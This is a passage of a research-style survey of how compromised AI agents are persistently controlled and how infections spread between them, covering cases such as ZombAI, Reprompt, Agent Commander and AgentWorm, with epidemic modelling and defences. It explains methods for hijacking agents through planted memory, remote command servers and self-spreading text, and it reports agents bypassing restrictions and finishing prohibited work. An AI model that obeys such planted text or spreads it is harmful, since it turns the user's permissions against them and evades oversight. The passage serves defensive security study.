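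Only some reads are dangerous in this way. Zha and Wang distinguish "exposed" reads, which put the file's contents into the model's context, from "opaque" reads, in which an ordinary program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as whether the format is valid. If someone inspecting a suspected compromise asks the agent to search its own memory for hostile text, the agent performs an exposed read while it still has all its permissions. A person can read the same file in a text editor without that risk.

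Zha and Wang say their argument inverts the traditional view of integrity, but Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s already barred trusted programs from reading less trusted data. Restricting writes also remains important in Zha and Wang's own results. When they removed one framework's permission to write files, the compromise could no longer persist, although it could still spread through messages. Their proposed re-entry defence also blocks the agent from writing to its most important configuration files. The argument is most useful for stores such as memory, which would be useless if nothing could be written to them.

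The evidence comes from Zha and Wang's own test systems. They withheld the frameworks' names and many details while the makers worked on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet reproduce the attacks or judge how common the weakness is.

### The host computer

An attacker who can make an agent run code may no longer need the model. Brodt and colleagues point out that the code can start a separate, conventional attack with its own means of persistence. The malicious program can use a startup entry or scheduled task, so the operating system will launch it regardless of what the user asks or how the model responds. It is therefore more certain to return after a restart than a stored instruction, which the model may ignore.

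Administrators have established tools for listing the programs that start automatically, and security software can report changes to that list. But an intruder with full control of the machine can interfere with these tools, so responders often rebuild the computer from a clean copy instead of removing individual files.

Rebuilding the computer doesn't clear a planted memory stored in a vendor's cloud or a hostile email in the user's mailbox. Restoring the agent's old workspace may also bring back an infected instruction file. Clearing the agent's memory doesn't remove a malicious program from the computer, and that program may be able to alter the agent's files again.

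## How attackers control a compromised agent remotely

An attacker who plants a fixed instruction to steal last month's invoices has to compromise the agent again to get the customer list. With command and control (C2), the planted text only has to make the agent check for new orders, which the attacker can choose later. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the step from a static threat to a controllable trojan.

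A control channel can also show the attacker whether the agent carried out an instruction. In AgentWorm's restart test, agents sometimes skipped the stored action. An attacker without a channel may never learn of such a failure, but one who can see the agent's replies can repeat the instruction.

An attacker can control an agent remotely only while it keeps contacting an outside system, and a defender may block or record each contact. An attack that does all its damage at once doesn't need a command-and-control (C2) channel, so Brodt and colleagues treat C2 as an optional stage of their kill chain.

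In slides for the Black Hat USA conference, Greshake (2023) showed a language model fetching instructions from an attacker's server and asked whether "LLM botnets" would follow. A botnet is a group of compromised machines under one controller's command.

### ZombAI and the two preconditions

According to Brodt and colleagues, C2 requires that the compromise already be persistent and that the application fetch untrusted data from the internet. Any agent that can browse the web meets the second condition as part of its normal work.

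Johann Rehberger, who had also published SpAIware, demonstrated remote control of ChatGPT in ZombAI. He disclosed it to OpenAI in early October 2024 and later presented it at Black Hat Europe. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how ChatGPT read one untrusted page, saved instructions to its long-term memory, and then kept returning to the web for new commands. Rehberger used these commands to change ChatGPT's memories about the user and to make it generate an image based on the false memories.

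ChatGPT had a safeguard that stopped it from opening arbitrary websites, but one of the sites it could open let anyone post. Rehberger posted his commands there. He could not get stolen data back through that site, so he had to find a second gap in the safeguard to complete the demonstration.

He recommended that OpenAI ask users to confirm new memories, tighten the list of trusted sites, and disable automatic tool use once untrusted data had entered the context window. His post doesn't mention a fix. But by the time Radware tested ZombieAgent, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory, which would have interfered with ZombAI too.

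### Reprompt and control within one session

*Reprompt*, published by the security company Varonis in January 2026, raises doubts about whether command and control (C2) requires persistence. Varonis reports that a user of Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, only had to click one link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot then took a series of orders from the researchers' server, which could base each order on the previous answer. The server could ask where the user lived, which files they had opened that day and what they had last discussed with Copilot.

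The exchange continued after the user closed the chat because the user's Copilot session remained valid. Copilot had a safeguard against leaking data, but it covered only the initial request, so Varonis advises vendors to apply such safeguards to every follow-up request too.

Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the problem in August 2025 and that a patch was in place by 13 January 2026. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports no evidence that real attackers used the method. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, was not affected.

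Brodt and colleagues count Reprompt as C2 and describe its persistence as limited to the session. But they define persistence as keeping a foothold across sessions, which Reprompt did not do. Either the definition is too narrow or C2 does not need persistence. The second reading is more useful in practice, because an attacker can control an agent for as long as the compromise lasts, even if that is only one session. Wiping an agent's memory between sessions limits how long an attacker can keep control, but an agent that works unattended for hours could carry out many of the attacker's commands before the wipe.

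### Agent Commander

ZombAI and Reprompt each involved one company's assistant. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a server that Rehberger demonstrated in March 2026, which could control several kinds of agent. He enrolled OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw using prompt injections in a document, an email and a website. The compromised agents then checked the server regularly for new tasks.

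With Agent Commander, the attacker describes a result in ordinary language and the agent works out how to get it. A conventional control server usually sends specific commands, so its operator has to know which ones will work on the victim's machine. In one test, Rehberger asked an agent to open an email inbox and send back a picture of it. He expects this approach to reduce the skill that attackers need.

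It also makes the results less predictable. Some compromised agents followed only part of their instructions, and one eventually stopped following them altogether. An OpenClaw agent noticed the planted instruction while summarising its daily notes. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks than other models, but Rehberger still found reliable ways to get past it.

Rehberger did not measure how often agents obeyed, but even an agent that usually obeys can often fail to complete an order with several parts. For example, if an agent follows each part of a five-part order with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it completes the whole order only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The attacker can correct some of these failures through the control channel by seeing which part is missing and asking for it again.

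Some of the weaknesses came from how people set up the agents. NanoClaw did not specify a model, so its underlying software defaulted to a very old one that was easy to hijack. OpenClaw's documentation mentions using a cheaper model for its regular background checks. Rehberger advises against this because weaker models are easier to hijack, and suggests saving money by running the checks less often instead.

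No single patch would fix all this. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities within a few weeks, and Rehberger recommends updating OpenClaw daily. He has not released Agent Commander publicly.

Other researchers have since described a possible route to a larger botnet. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine popular AI platforms were vulnerable to an attack that exploits details the models make up. This finding does not show that anyone had built such a botnet.

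### When an agent installs ordinary malware

Rehberger also uses the name "ZombAI" for attacks in which the model does not take the attacker's later orders. In October 2024 he tested Claude Computer Use, a newly released system that let Anthropic's model operate a computer. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* reports that a web page got Claude to download and run an implant, a program that connects a machine to an attacker's server. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

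Once the implant was running, Rehberger could control the computer without further help from Claude. Brodt and colleagues therefore treat the model only as the entry point. A better-trained model might have refused to run the implant, but it could not have stopped it afterwards.

### AI services as relays

In a relay attack, ordinary malware already on a computer exchanges messages with the attacker through an AI service. The attacker has not compromised an agent, and the victim may not use AI.

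In July 2025, Microsoft found a backdoor while investigating an intrusion that had lasted several months. The intruders' aim appeared to be espionage. The backdoor, which Microsoft (2025) named SesameOp, received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants on OpenAI's models, and returned the results the same way.

SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API to store and collect messages, but did not use it to run a model. The malware itself decrypted the orders and carried them out. Microsoft says the case involved misuse of normal features, not a vulnerability. OpenAI disabled an API key and an account that it believed the intruders had used. It had already planned to retire the API in August 2026.

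Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) demonstrates how malware can use an AI assistant as a relay. Malware on a Windows computer asked Copilot or Grok, xAI's assistant, to read a page on the researchers' website. The assistant's answer contained a command, which the malware carried out by opening the Windows calculator. The malware never contacted the researchers' server directly, and it needed no account or API key.

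Check Point informed both companies and says Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Techzine reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said attackers on compromised systems will always try to exploit whatever services are available, including AI services. Check Point had not seen anyone use the method in a real campaign.

The table compares these cases by what carried out the attacker's orders, which largely determines what a defender has to remove.

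| Case | What carried out the orders | The model's part in the control channel | What a defender has to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombAI | ChatGPT | Fetched and followed the orders | The planted memory |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Fetched and followed the orders | The hijacked session |
| Agent Commander | Agents such as OpenClaw | Fetched and followed the orders, sometimes only in part | The stored instruction |
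| Claude Computer Use | An implant | None after installing the implant | The implant |
| Copilot and Grok relay | Malware on the computer | Passed on the orders | The malware |
| SesameOp | Malware on the computer | None | The malware |

Some malware asks a model to make decisions instead of using it to relay an attacker's orders. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) summarises the security group Cisco Talos's analysis of a Windows implant that can consult DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. The implant acts on the models' most common answer, so no person has to issue each order. Talos had not confirmed that anyone had used it in an attack, and the public sample contained dummy credentials.

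### How this differs from C2 through email or file storage

Attackers were hiding commands in legitimate web services long before they tried AI services. Check Point gives Gmail, Dropbox and Notion as examples. Companies usually allow traffic to such services, so a connection to one doesn't look suspicious. But the provider can close the attacker's account.

SesameOp fits this older pattern almost exactly, and OpenAI cut off its channel in the usual way. The Copilot and Grok relay was harder to shut down because the malware used the assistants anonymously. With no account to close, Microsoft had to change the service itself.

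In a conventional malware infection, investigators can look for an unfamiliar program connecting to Gmail or Dropbox. With ZombAI or Agent Commander, the connection is made by the agent itself, which the user installed and expects to browse the web. An order in ordinary English may also look much like the other text an agent reads.

### Why blocking known bad addresses works poorly

A blocklist stops connections to addresses already identified as malicious. It would not have stopped SesameOp, which connected to OpenAI, or the Check Point malware, which connected to Copilot and Grok. A company could block those services, but then its staff couldn't use them either.

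Even when an attacker runs their own server, as in Agent Commander, defenders can add its address to a blocklist only after someone has discovered it. Rehberger also expects compromised agents to check in only occasionally, which would leave fewer connections to discover.

A company's own blocklist also doesn't block pages that a hosted assistant fetches through its provider's servers, because that traffic bypasses the company's network, as with ZombieAgent.

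Checking which program is making a connection is often more useful than checking where the connection goes. Microsoft published a search that lists the programs contacting OpenAI's API on a company's devices. A connection from a program that has no reason to use AI deserves investigation. The search would help find SesameOp, but not a hijacked agent that is supposed to contact the same service. Check Point recommends treating AI services as important exit points from a company's network and watching for automated or unusual use.

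### What outbound allow lists can do

An outbound allow list blocks every connection except those to approved destinations. Unlike a blocklist, it can stop a connection to a server that nobody has reported yet. If the network enforces the list, it applies to an implant as well as to the agent, and the model can't override it.

A list of permitted domains may not stop an attacker who can run a server under one of them. In June 2025 OpenAI gave Codex, its cloud-based coding agent, optional internet access. Access was off by default, and users could write their own list of permitted domains or choose a preset list of 71. Rehberger found that the preset list included a domain under which anyone could rent a server. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, he reports using such a server to take control of the machine running Codex.

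Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and the company closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. OpenAI's documentation warned about the risks of internet access, but a user who chose the preset list could reasonably have assumed that outsiders did not control any of the destinations. Rehberger recommends allowing only the exact domains the agent needs.

An exact domain on an allow list can still become unsafe if its owner changes. Brodt and colleagues cite ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain for $5 and use it to receive customer records, because the domain was still on the allow list. Whoever maintains an allow list therefore needs to keep checking who owns each domain.

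ZombAI shows a further limit of allow lists, because its orders came through a genuine site whose owner had not changed. A coding agent may need to read public bug reports, and an email agent has to read email, so an allow list cannot keep out every order that arrives through those sources. It can still make it harder for the agent to send data to the attacker, and Rehberger needed a second gap to get data out.

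Switching off internet access gives much stronger protection for tasks that don't need it, such as reviewing a fixed copy of some code, because the agent cannot fetch new instructions.

### Separate identities for agents

Many agents log in as their users, so an attacker who controls one can use whatever access its user has given it. Rehberger runs OpenClaw on a dedicated computer, without administrator rights, and gives it separate accounts and inboxes. This limits what an attacker can do through the agent, but doesn't prevent remote control.

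A separate identity also makes it easier to respond to a compromise, because the owner can suspend the agent's accounts and replace its passwords and keys without locking out the user. Rehberger recommends preparing for this by automating the replacement of credentials where possible and having a switch that disables the agent immediately. Responding is harder without a separate identity. In Reprompt, Copilot was acting through the user's own session, and closing the chat did not stop it.

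Giving an agent its own account doesn't protect the user's data if that account can access all of it. For example, an email agent with its own login can still leak the user's entire mailbox if it has permission to read it.

### What providers can shut down

The provider of a hosted assistant can change it for every user at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot after Reprompt. OpenClaw users run it on their own machines and have to install each update, so nobody can change every copy at once. An agent's model provider could suspend the owner's account, but this would also stop the agent's legitimate work, and the owner might switch to another model without finding the planted instruction.

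Disabling an attacker's account works best when the attacker depends on that particular account, as in SesameOp. Even there, this cut only the channel through OpenAI. The victim still had to remove the malware and the other tools that the intruders had installed on its computers.

To counter anonymous relays, Check Point recommends that providers require users to log in before an assistant fetches web pages. This would give the provider an account to suspend, although an attacker could open another or steal one. Neely points out that the malware consulting several models also depends on the models' providers, whose refusals, usage limits and account controls could interrupt it. However, a provider can act only if it recognises the misuse among many legitimate automated requests.

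## How an infection spreads from agent to agent

An infection spreads when one agent's output becomes another agent's input and the receiving agent acts on it. For the infection to continue, the receiving agent must also pass the hostile text on. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) stress in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that exposure alone is not enough, because an agent that reads the text and ignores it ends the chain.

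Many agents exchange free text in their normal work. Sub-agents report to the agent that started them, email assistants write to each other's users, and coding agents read files that other coding agents have edited. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic trading systems and found that agents pass free text to one another in 10 of them.

Spread matters to an attacker because the agents that read outside text may not have the most useful permissions. Zha and Wang infected an agent that could only handle files and messages. It sent the hostile text through a shared channel to a second agent that could run commands and use the network. The second agent then carried out the attacker's instructions with its own permissions.

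Wu and colleagues tested four model setups in 20 scenarios to see how readily agents continue harmful work that another agent has begun. The agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited a record of unfinished work that was already leading to such an action. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked directly for the same result, so an agent that refuses a harmful request may still finish a harmful job. However, the researchers inserted the record as the agent's own earlier work, and agents may give less weight to an ordinary message from a stranger.

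### Early experiments: Morris II, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that the researchers built themselves. When one of these assistants drafts an email, it searches the user's stored mail for relevant messages and adds them to the context window. If the search returns an email from an attacker, the model may copy the hostile text into the draft, along with private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant then stores that email, and the process can repeat.

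The researchers used real emails from Enron, a failed US energy company. About one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant, so how fast the worm would spread depends on how much people write. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 20 emails a day to new people would infect about four others daily, while one that drafts one email a week would take about five weeks to infect another.

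Cohen and colleagues call Morris II a "zero-click" worm because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the hostile email automatically. It also notes that the experiment showed the worm was feasible but did not involve one spreading over public email. Cohen and colleagues avoided testing existing products so that they wouldn't release a worm.

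Copying itself also made the worm easier to catch. The researchers built a filter that checks for unusual similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every attack in their evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) studied agents that work together inside one application. One agent read an outside document, and others summarised, edited or built on its output. The study tested hostile text that told each agent to pass on the whole text, and compared it with a version that gave an instruction only to the next agent. When all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying version's success rate in attacks involving scams, malware links and false content was 14% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

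Self-copying mattered more when each agent saw only part of the history, because the version without it had trouble getting past the second agent. But copying also gave the agents more to do. In data theft, which required several agents to cooperate, the version that didn't copy itself did better as the number of agents grew, provided they shared the full history.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, but more dangerous once compromised. Among failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model made mistakes or did nothing. A weak model can therefore slow an infection by failing to carry out the attack, but this protection disappears as models improve.

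Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. They infected one agent by replacing its instructions. The infection reached every agent after about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The researchers describe the spread as more efficient in larger populations, relative to their size, but repeated doubling would produce the same pattern. If each infected agent infects at most one partner per turn, the infection needs at least four turns to reach 10 agents and at least six to reach 50.

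The outbreak depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The successful text raised its own score. When the text lacked this feature, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection died out after about three turns.

Johann Rehberger's *AgentHopper*, published by Embrace The Red in August 2025, describes a proof of concept that used real coding tools rather than simulated applications. It could spread between GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. A compromised agent ran a conventional program, which placed hostile text in the developer's shared code repositories. When another developer downloaded the code and their agent processed it, that agent could become infected.

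The vendors had fixed the flaws before Rehberger published the work, and AgentHopper asked for approval before changing each repository. Rehberger did not measure an infection rate. Brodt and colleagues classify AgentHopper as an AI worm, but Rehberger calls it a virus and compares it to the viruses that once spread on floppy disks. The comparison fits because the infection reaches a new machine only when a developer fetches infected code, though developers fetch code so often that this would not slow it much.

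### AgentWorm's infection experiment

AgentWorm, by Zhang and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments and has the clearest measurements. The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on one physical machine. The copies shared no files or session history and could communicate only through a relay that imitated a messaging service. The whole system was on an isolated private network.

The researchers tested five models with the same three routes (a web page, a skill or a direct message) and three harmful actions as in the restart test. The actions were collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new orders from an attacker's server. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

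The researchers set up the first infected agent by hand, then let the agents interact without further help. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. A trial counted as a success only if the target changed its instruction file, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed on the infection in a new conversation.

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The table shows the success rate for each model and route.

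| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route for every model except MiniMax-M2.5. Most attacks on GLM-5 through web pages and direct messages failed, but 90% of those through skills succeeded. One likely reason is that agents normally follow a skill's setup instructions, whereas a request from another agent to change an instruction file looks more suspicious.

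Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures with MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to errors in handling the models' output, not to refusals. The two models' rates might therefore have been even higher with more reliable software.

Success also varied somewhat with the harmful action, at 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching orders. With 750 trials per action, the gap of 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be due to chance, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that success was strictly independent of the action. For GLM-5, the direct-message route succeeded 62% of the time when the action was collecting information and only 16% when it was fetching orders.

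The attacker succeeded more often with repeated attempts. Kimi-K2.5's success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% after up to three, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 54% to 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the expected rates after three would have been 53% and 90%. Targets that resisted once were therefore more likely than average to resist again, although later attempts still succeeded against many of them.

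Some agents passed on the infection without carrying out the harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 performed the action in 48% of trials but passed on the hostile text in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Checking only for harmful commands would miss them.

The researchers also adapted the skill route to the Hermes agent, using MiniMax-M2.5. Their original skills failed Hermes's security scan every time, but reworked versions passed it. The attack then succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. The scan and Hermes's practice of loading a skill's full text only when needed made the attack harder.

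### Why copies rewritten by a model degrade

To measure how far a worm can travel when each victim has to infect the next, Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of infection, 30 for each route, and capped each chain at five hops. The mean length was 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages.

When an infection spreads through skills or web pages, an infected agent passes on a pointer to a package or page, so every victim receives the same text however many agents have shared the pointer. In the direct-message route, the model has to write out the hostile text again and may paraphrase it.

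Small changes then build up. Zhang and colleagues found that an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer, and that directions for changing the instruction file became vaguer. The next model then has less reason to obey, because it receives a suggestion, and less information about what to do, because the directions are vague. If it obeys anyway, it rewrites a text already weaker than the original.

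Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, saw the same drift in ideas that agents passed to one another. In one chain, a message about the supremacy of US technology gradually became one about the computer system the agents were running on. The agents kept spreading it, but its original purpose had disappeared. A degraded worm may therefore stop doing what its author wanted before it stops spreading. When agents copied the text word for word, the infection rate stayed roughly constant after the second hop.

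Degradation is not a dependable defence, though. Through direct messages, 74% of hops in AgentWorm's chains succeeded. At that rate, an agent that contacts five others causes 3.7 new infections on average, so an outbreak could grow even though many chains end. Growth stops only if the rate keeps falling as copies get worse, and the test ended at five hops, which is too early to tell whether it does. Zha and Wang also report, without giving figures, that text designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing kept more of its intent than ordinary text.

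Passing on a pointer avoids degradation, but it makes every copy of the infection depend on the same page or package. If the host removes it, infected agents may stay infected, but they can no longer infect others this way.

### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number active in April 2026. In their model, an agent is either infected or susceptible, and a cleaned agent can be reinfected immediately.

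Suppose an infected agent contacts k others in each cycle, and each contact infects a clean agent with probability s. As long as almost all other agents are clean, the infected agent causes an average of ks new infections per cycle. With five contacts per cycle, that is 4.2 new infections for MiniMax-M2.5 (5 × 0.84) and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 (5 × 0.40).

The number of infected agents then grows by a factor of 1 + ks per cycle, before any clean-up. If people or automated tools clean a share c of infected agents each cycle, the remaining infected share is 1 − c. The researchers converted both figures to continuous rates:

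b = ln(1 + ks)

g = −ln(1 − c)

Here b is the rate of infection and g is the rate of clean-up. If i is the infected share of the population, it changes at the rate

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − g·i

The factor 1 − i is there because contacting an agent that is already infected has no effect. As the infection spreads, more and more contacts are wasted in this way. The outbreak levels off when new infections equal clean-ups, which happens at

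i = 1 − g/b

For Kimi-K2.5 with five contacts, b is ln 3, or about 1.10. With 5% clean-up per cycle, g is about 0.05, and the infected share levels off at about 95%. With 50% clean-up, g is about 0.69, and the share levels off at about 37%.

The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one agent causes while it stays infected, when all other agents are susceptible. In this model it equals b/g. The infection persists if b/g is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that Kephart and White found a similar threshold for ordinary computer viruses.

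| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Clean-up per cycle | New infections per cycle at the start | Reproduction number | Infected share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 4.2 | 32 | 97% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 21 | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0% |

In the last row, each infected agent contacts only one other agent per cycle. Clean-ups outnumber new infections, so the infection dies out.

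Zhang and colleagues label the number of new infections per cycle "R₀", the usual symbol for the reproduction number. The label is misleading because the two numbers can differ greatly. With 5% clean-up, an agent that starts by causing two infections per cycle stays infected for many cycles and causes far more than two in total.

The equations also give the amount of clean-up needed to end an outbreak. Setting g equal to b gives

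c = ks/(1 + ks)

With five contacts, clean-up would have to reach 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. The model therefore implies that clean-up alone can prevent a widespread infection if it is frequent enough, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Whether that is practical depends on the length of a cycle, which the model does not specify. Cleaning two thirds of infected agents every month might be feasible, but doing so every few minutes would require automation.

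### How far to trust the projection

The mathematics is sound, but several of the inputs are guesses. Zhang and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that a typical OpenClaw agent contacts five others, and the table shows how much this number matters. When they varied it, they found that, at the average success rate and with 50% clean-up, the infection survived with two contacts per cycle but not with one.

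The model also assumes uniform mixing, where any agent is equally likely to contact any other. Real agents probably exchange most of their messages with the same few partners. If six agents talk only to each other, an infection in one can spread to the other five but no further. An infection can spread between groups only through an agent that belongs to more than one.

Papadopoulos and colleagues infected one of six coding agents working on a shared project and found that the pattern of connections had a large effect on the spread. The infection spread much better when that agent could message all the others than when it could reach them only through a single intermediary. It often failed to get past the intermediary.

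The model also assumes that each contact gives the infected agent three attempts, with up to eight turns each, because its success rates come from trials that allowed this. Few agents would have that much time with every new contact. If each contact allowed only one attempt, Kimi-K2.5's success rate would be 22%, and five contacts would cause 1.1 new infections per cycle instead of 2.0. At 50% clean-up, the infected share would then level off at about 7% instead of 37%.

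Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test channel was simpler than a real one. It had no human observers, who might notice an agent asking others to change their instruction files. It also lacked the normal flow of messages, which could distract agents from the hostile text. So they expect an infection to spread more slowly in practice than in their tests.

The agents ran with OpenClaw's default settings, which leave off the sandbox that prevented the altered instruction file from surviving. This setup seems fairly realistic, since none of the 14 active deployments whose configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had enabled the sandbox. But people who publish their configuration files may not be typical users.

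The experiment did not include leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Four of the five models tested were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The selection was therefore reasonable for OpenClaw, but it provides weaker evidence about agents in general.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested some of the missing models, although newer versions have since appeared. They used pairs of agents with a simplified design inspired by OpenClaw and wiped each agent's context between meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the hostile text in its instruction file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance.

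Agents with a coding task spread the infection less, mainly because the task distracted them from passing it on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the instruction file made agents almost totally immune. Some of these agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the hostile text.

An outbreak would spread more slowly if the agents ran a mix of models. If half of them ran an immune model, an infected MiniMax-M2.5 agent would cause 2.1 new infections per cycle instead of 4.2, because half of its contacts would be with immune agents. No more than half of the agents could ever be infected.

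The most direct evidence against a rapid outbreak comes from a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of it, in which an infected agent could reach others only through public posts. Their method for developing self-spreading text had worked in private conversations but failed in the imitation. Agents trusted posts less than private messages, unrelated posts distracted them, and reposts diluted the message. The researchers achieved moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only by combining the text with a conventional malicious script. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such text but no evidence that any had been very successful.

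The projection could also be too low. It counts only agents that both pass on the infection and carry out the harmful action, so it leaves out carriers, which only pass it on. Zhang and colleagues also used fixed templates for their hostile text, while a real attacker could revise the text after each failure. These effects make it hard to estimate even roughly how large a real outbreak would be.

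### Spread between platforms

In May 2026 Zha and Wang reported infections that crossed between different kinds of agent, which means a worm can reach users of more than one platform. Messaging services such as Slack and Telegram connected the agents in their three frameworks.

The infection travelled three hops within each framework and, in another test, three hops across different frameworks. Nobody had to intervene after the researchers sent the first message. Each infected agent sent the hostile text to a shared channel during a scheduled task, and another agent picked it up there. The infection's speed depended mainly on how often the agents ran these tasks, so agents that ran them every few minutes could spread it within minutes.

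Zha and Wang did not have to adapt the text to each framework, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to rework AgentWorm for Hermes. The studies used different methods, so this does not necessarily mean that crossing platforms is easy, but it does show that different software is not a barrier in itself. Most agents can read the same English sentence, whereas conventional malware often fails on an unfamiliar operating system because its code cannot run there.

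The study provides much weaker evidence about how often such an infection would succeed. Zha and Wang report a 100% success rate for both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not say how many trials they ran. Both models are small and were already old by 2026. Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies mainly in the architecture rather than in particular models, but this needs a broader test, because AgentWorm's results varied from 40% to 84% across five models, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found one model that was immune.

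Restricting permissions had a clearer effect. When Zha and Wang stopped an agent from sending messages, the agent stayed infected but could not spread the infection. This is a simple way to contain an infection when an agent doesn't need to contact others, but it wouldn't suit an email assistant, which has to send messages.

### Spread without a malware author

Agents can also pass unsafe ideas to each other when nobody has attacked them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a public programming wiki, in May and June 2026. Wu and colleagues cite a count of about 18,000 posts and report that the agents used these pages to exchange answers and ways around restrictions, with no malware author involved.

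Such exchanges need a channel, and the people running the agents may not know that one exists. Wu and colleagues examined 14 cases from public software for testing agents, where each agent is supposed to work alone. In one widely used setup, they could move data between two environments meant to be separate because both were on the same default network. They supplied the address themselves and used no AI model, so the test showed that the channel was open but not that an agent would find it.

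The researchers stopped the transfer by disconnecting the receiving environment from the network. Programs inside the environment could still run. Harbor, another testing system, gives each project its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed there under its default settings.

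## Real attacks on coding agents and other deployed AI tools

The best-documented attacks on AI agents outside the lab have targeted software developers. Some exposed thousands of people. Most relied on stolen credentials and ordinary malicious code, and few depended on deceiving a model.

### Why attackers target coding agents

A coding agent usually runs on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions. That computer is likely to hold keys to cloud services, code repositories and package registries. The agent routinely runs commands and installs packages, so an attacker who can influence it may not need to exploit another flaw.

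Developers' credentials are also unusually valuable because many give write access to software that other people install. An attacker with one developer's stolen key can publish malicious code to everyone who uses that developer's packages, including other developers with keys of their own.

Agents have also given attackers new things to steal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that one worm collected API keys for nine language model providers. Records of past agent sessions can also contain passwords and keys, which contributed to the Cursor incident described below.

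### From Shai-Hulud to SANDWORM_MODE

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a system for building software. According to *Miasma Worm*, a June 2026 report from the software security company SafeDep, the attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories. The malware used the victims' Claude, Q and Gemini command-line agents to search for secrets. Because it was already running on their computers, it could give the agents a task directly, as a user would.

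The Shai-Hulud worm also appeared in 2025 and spread through npm packages. A malicious package stole a credential with write access, and the worm used it to copy itself into whatever that credential could reach. The copies then stole credentials from more developers, and this cycle doesn't require an AI model.

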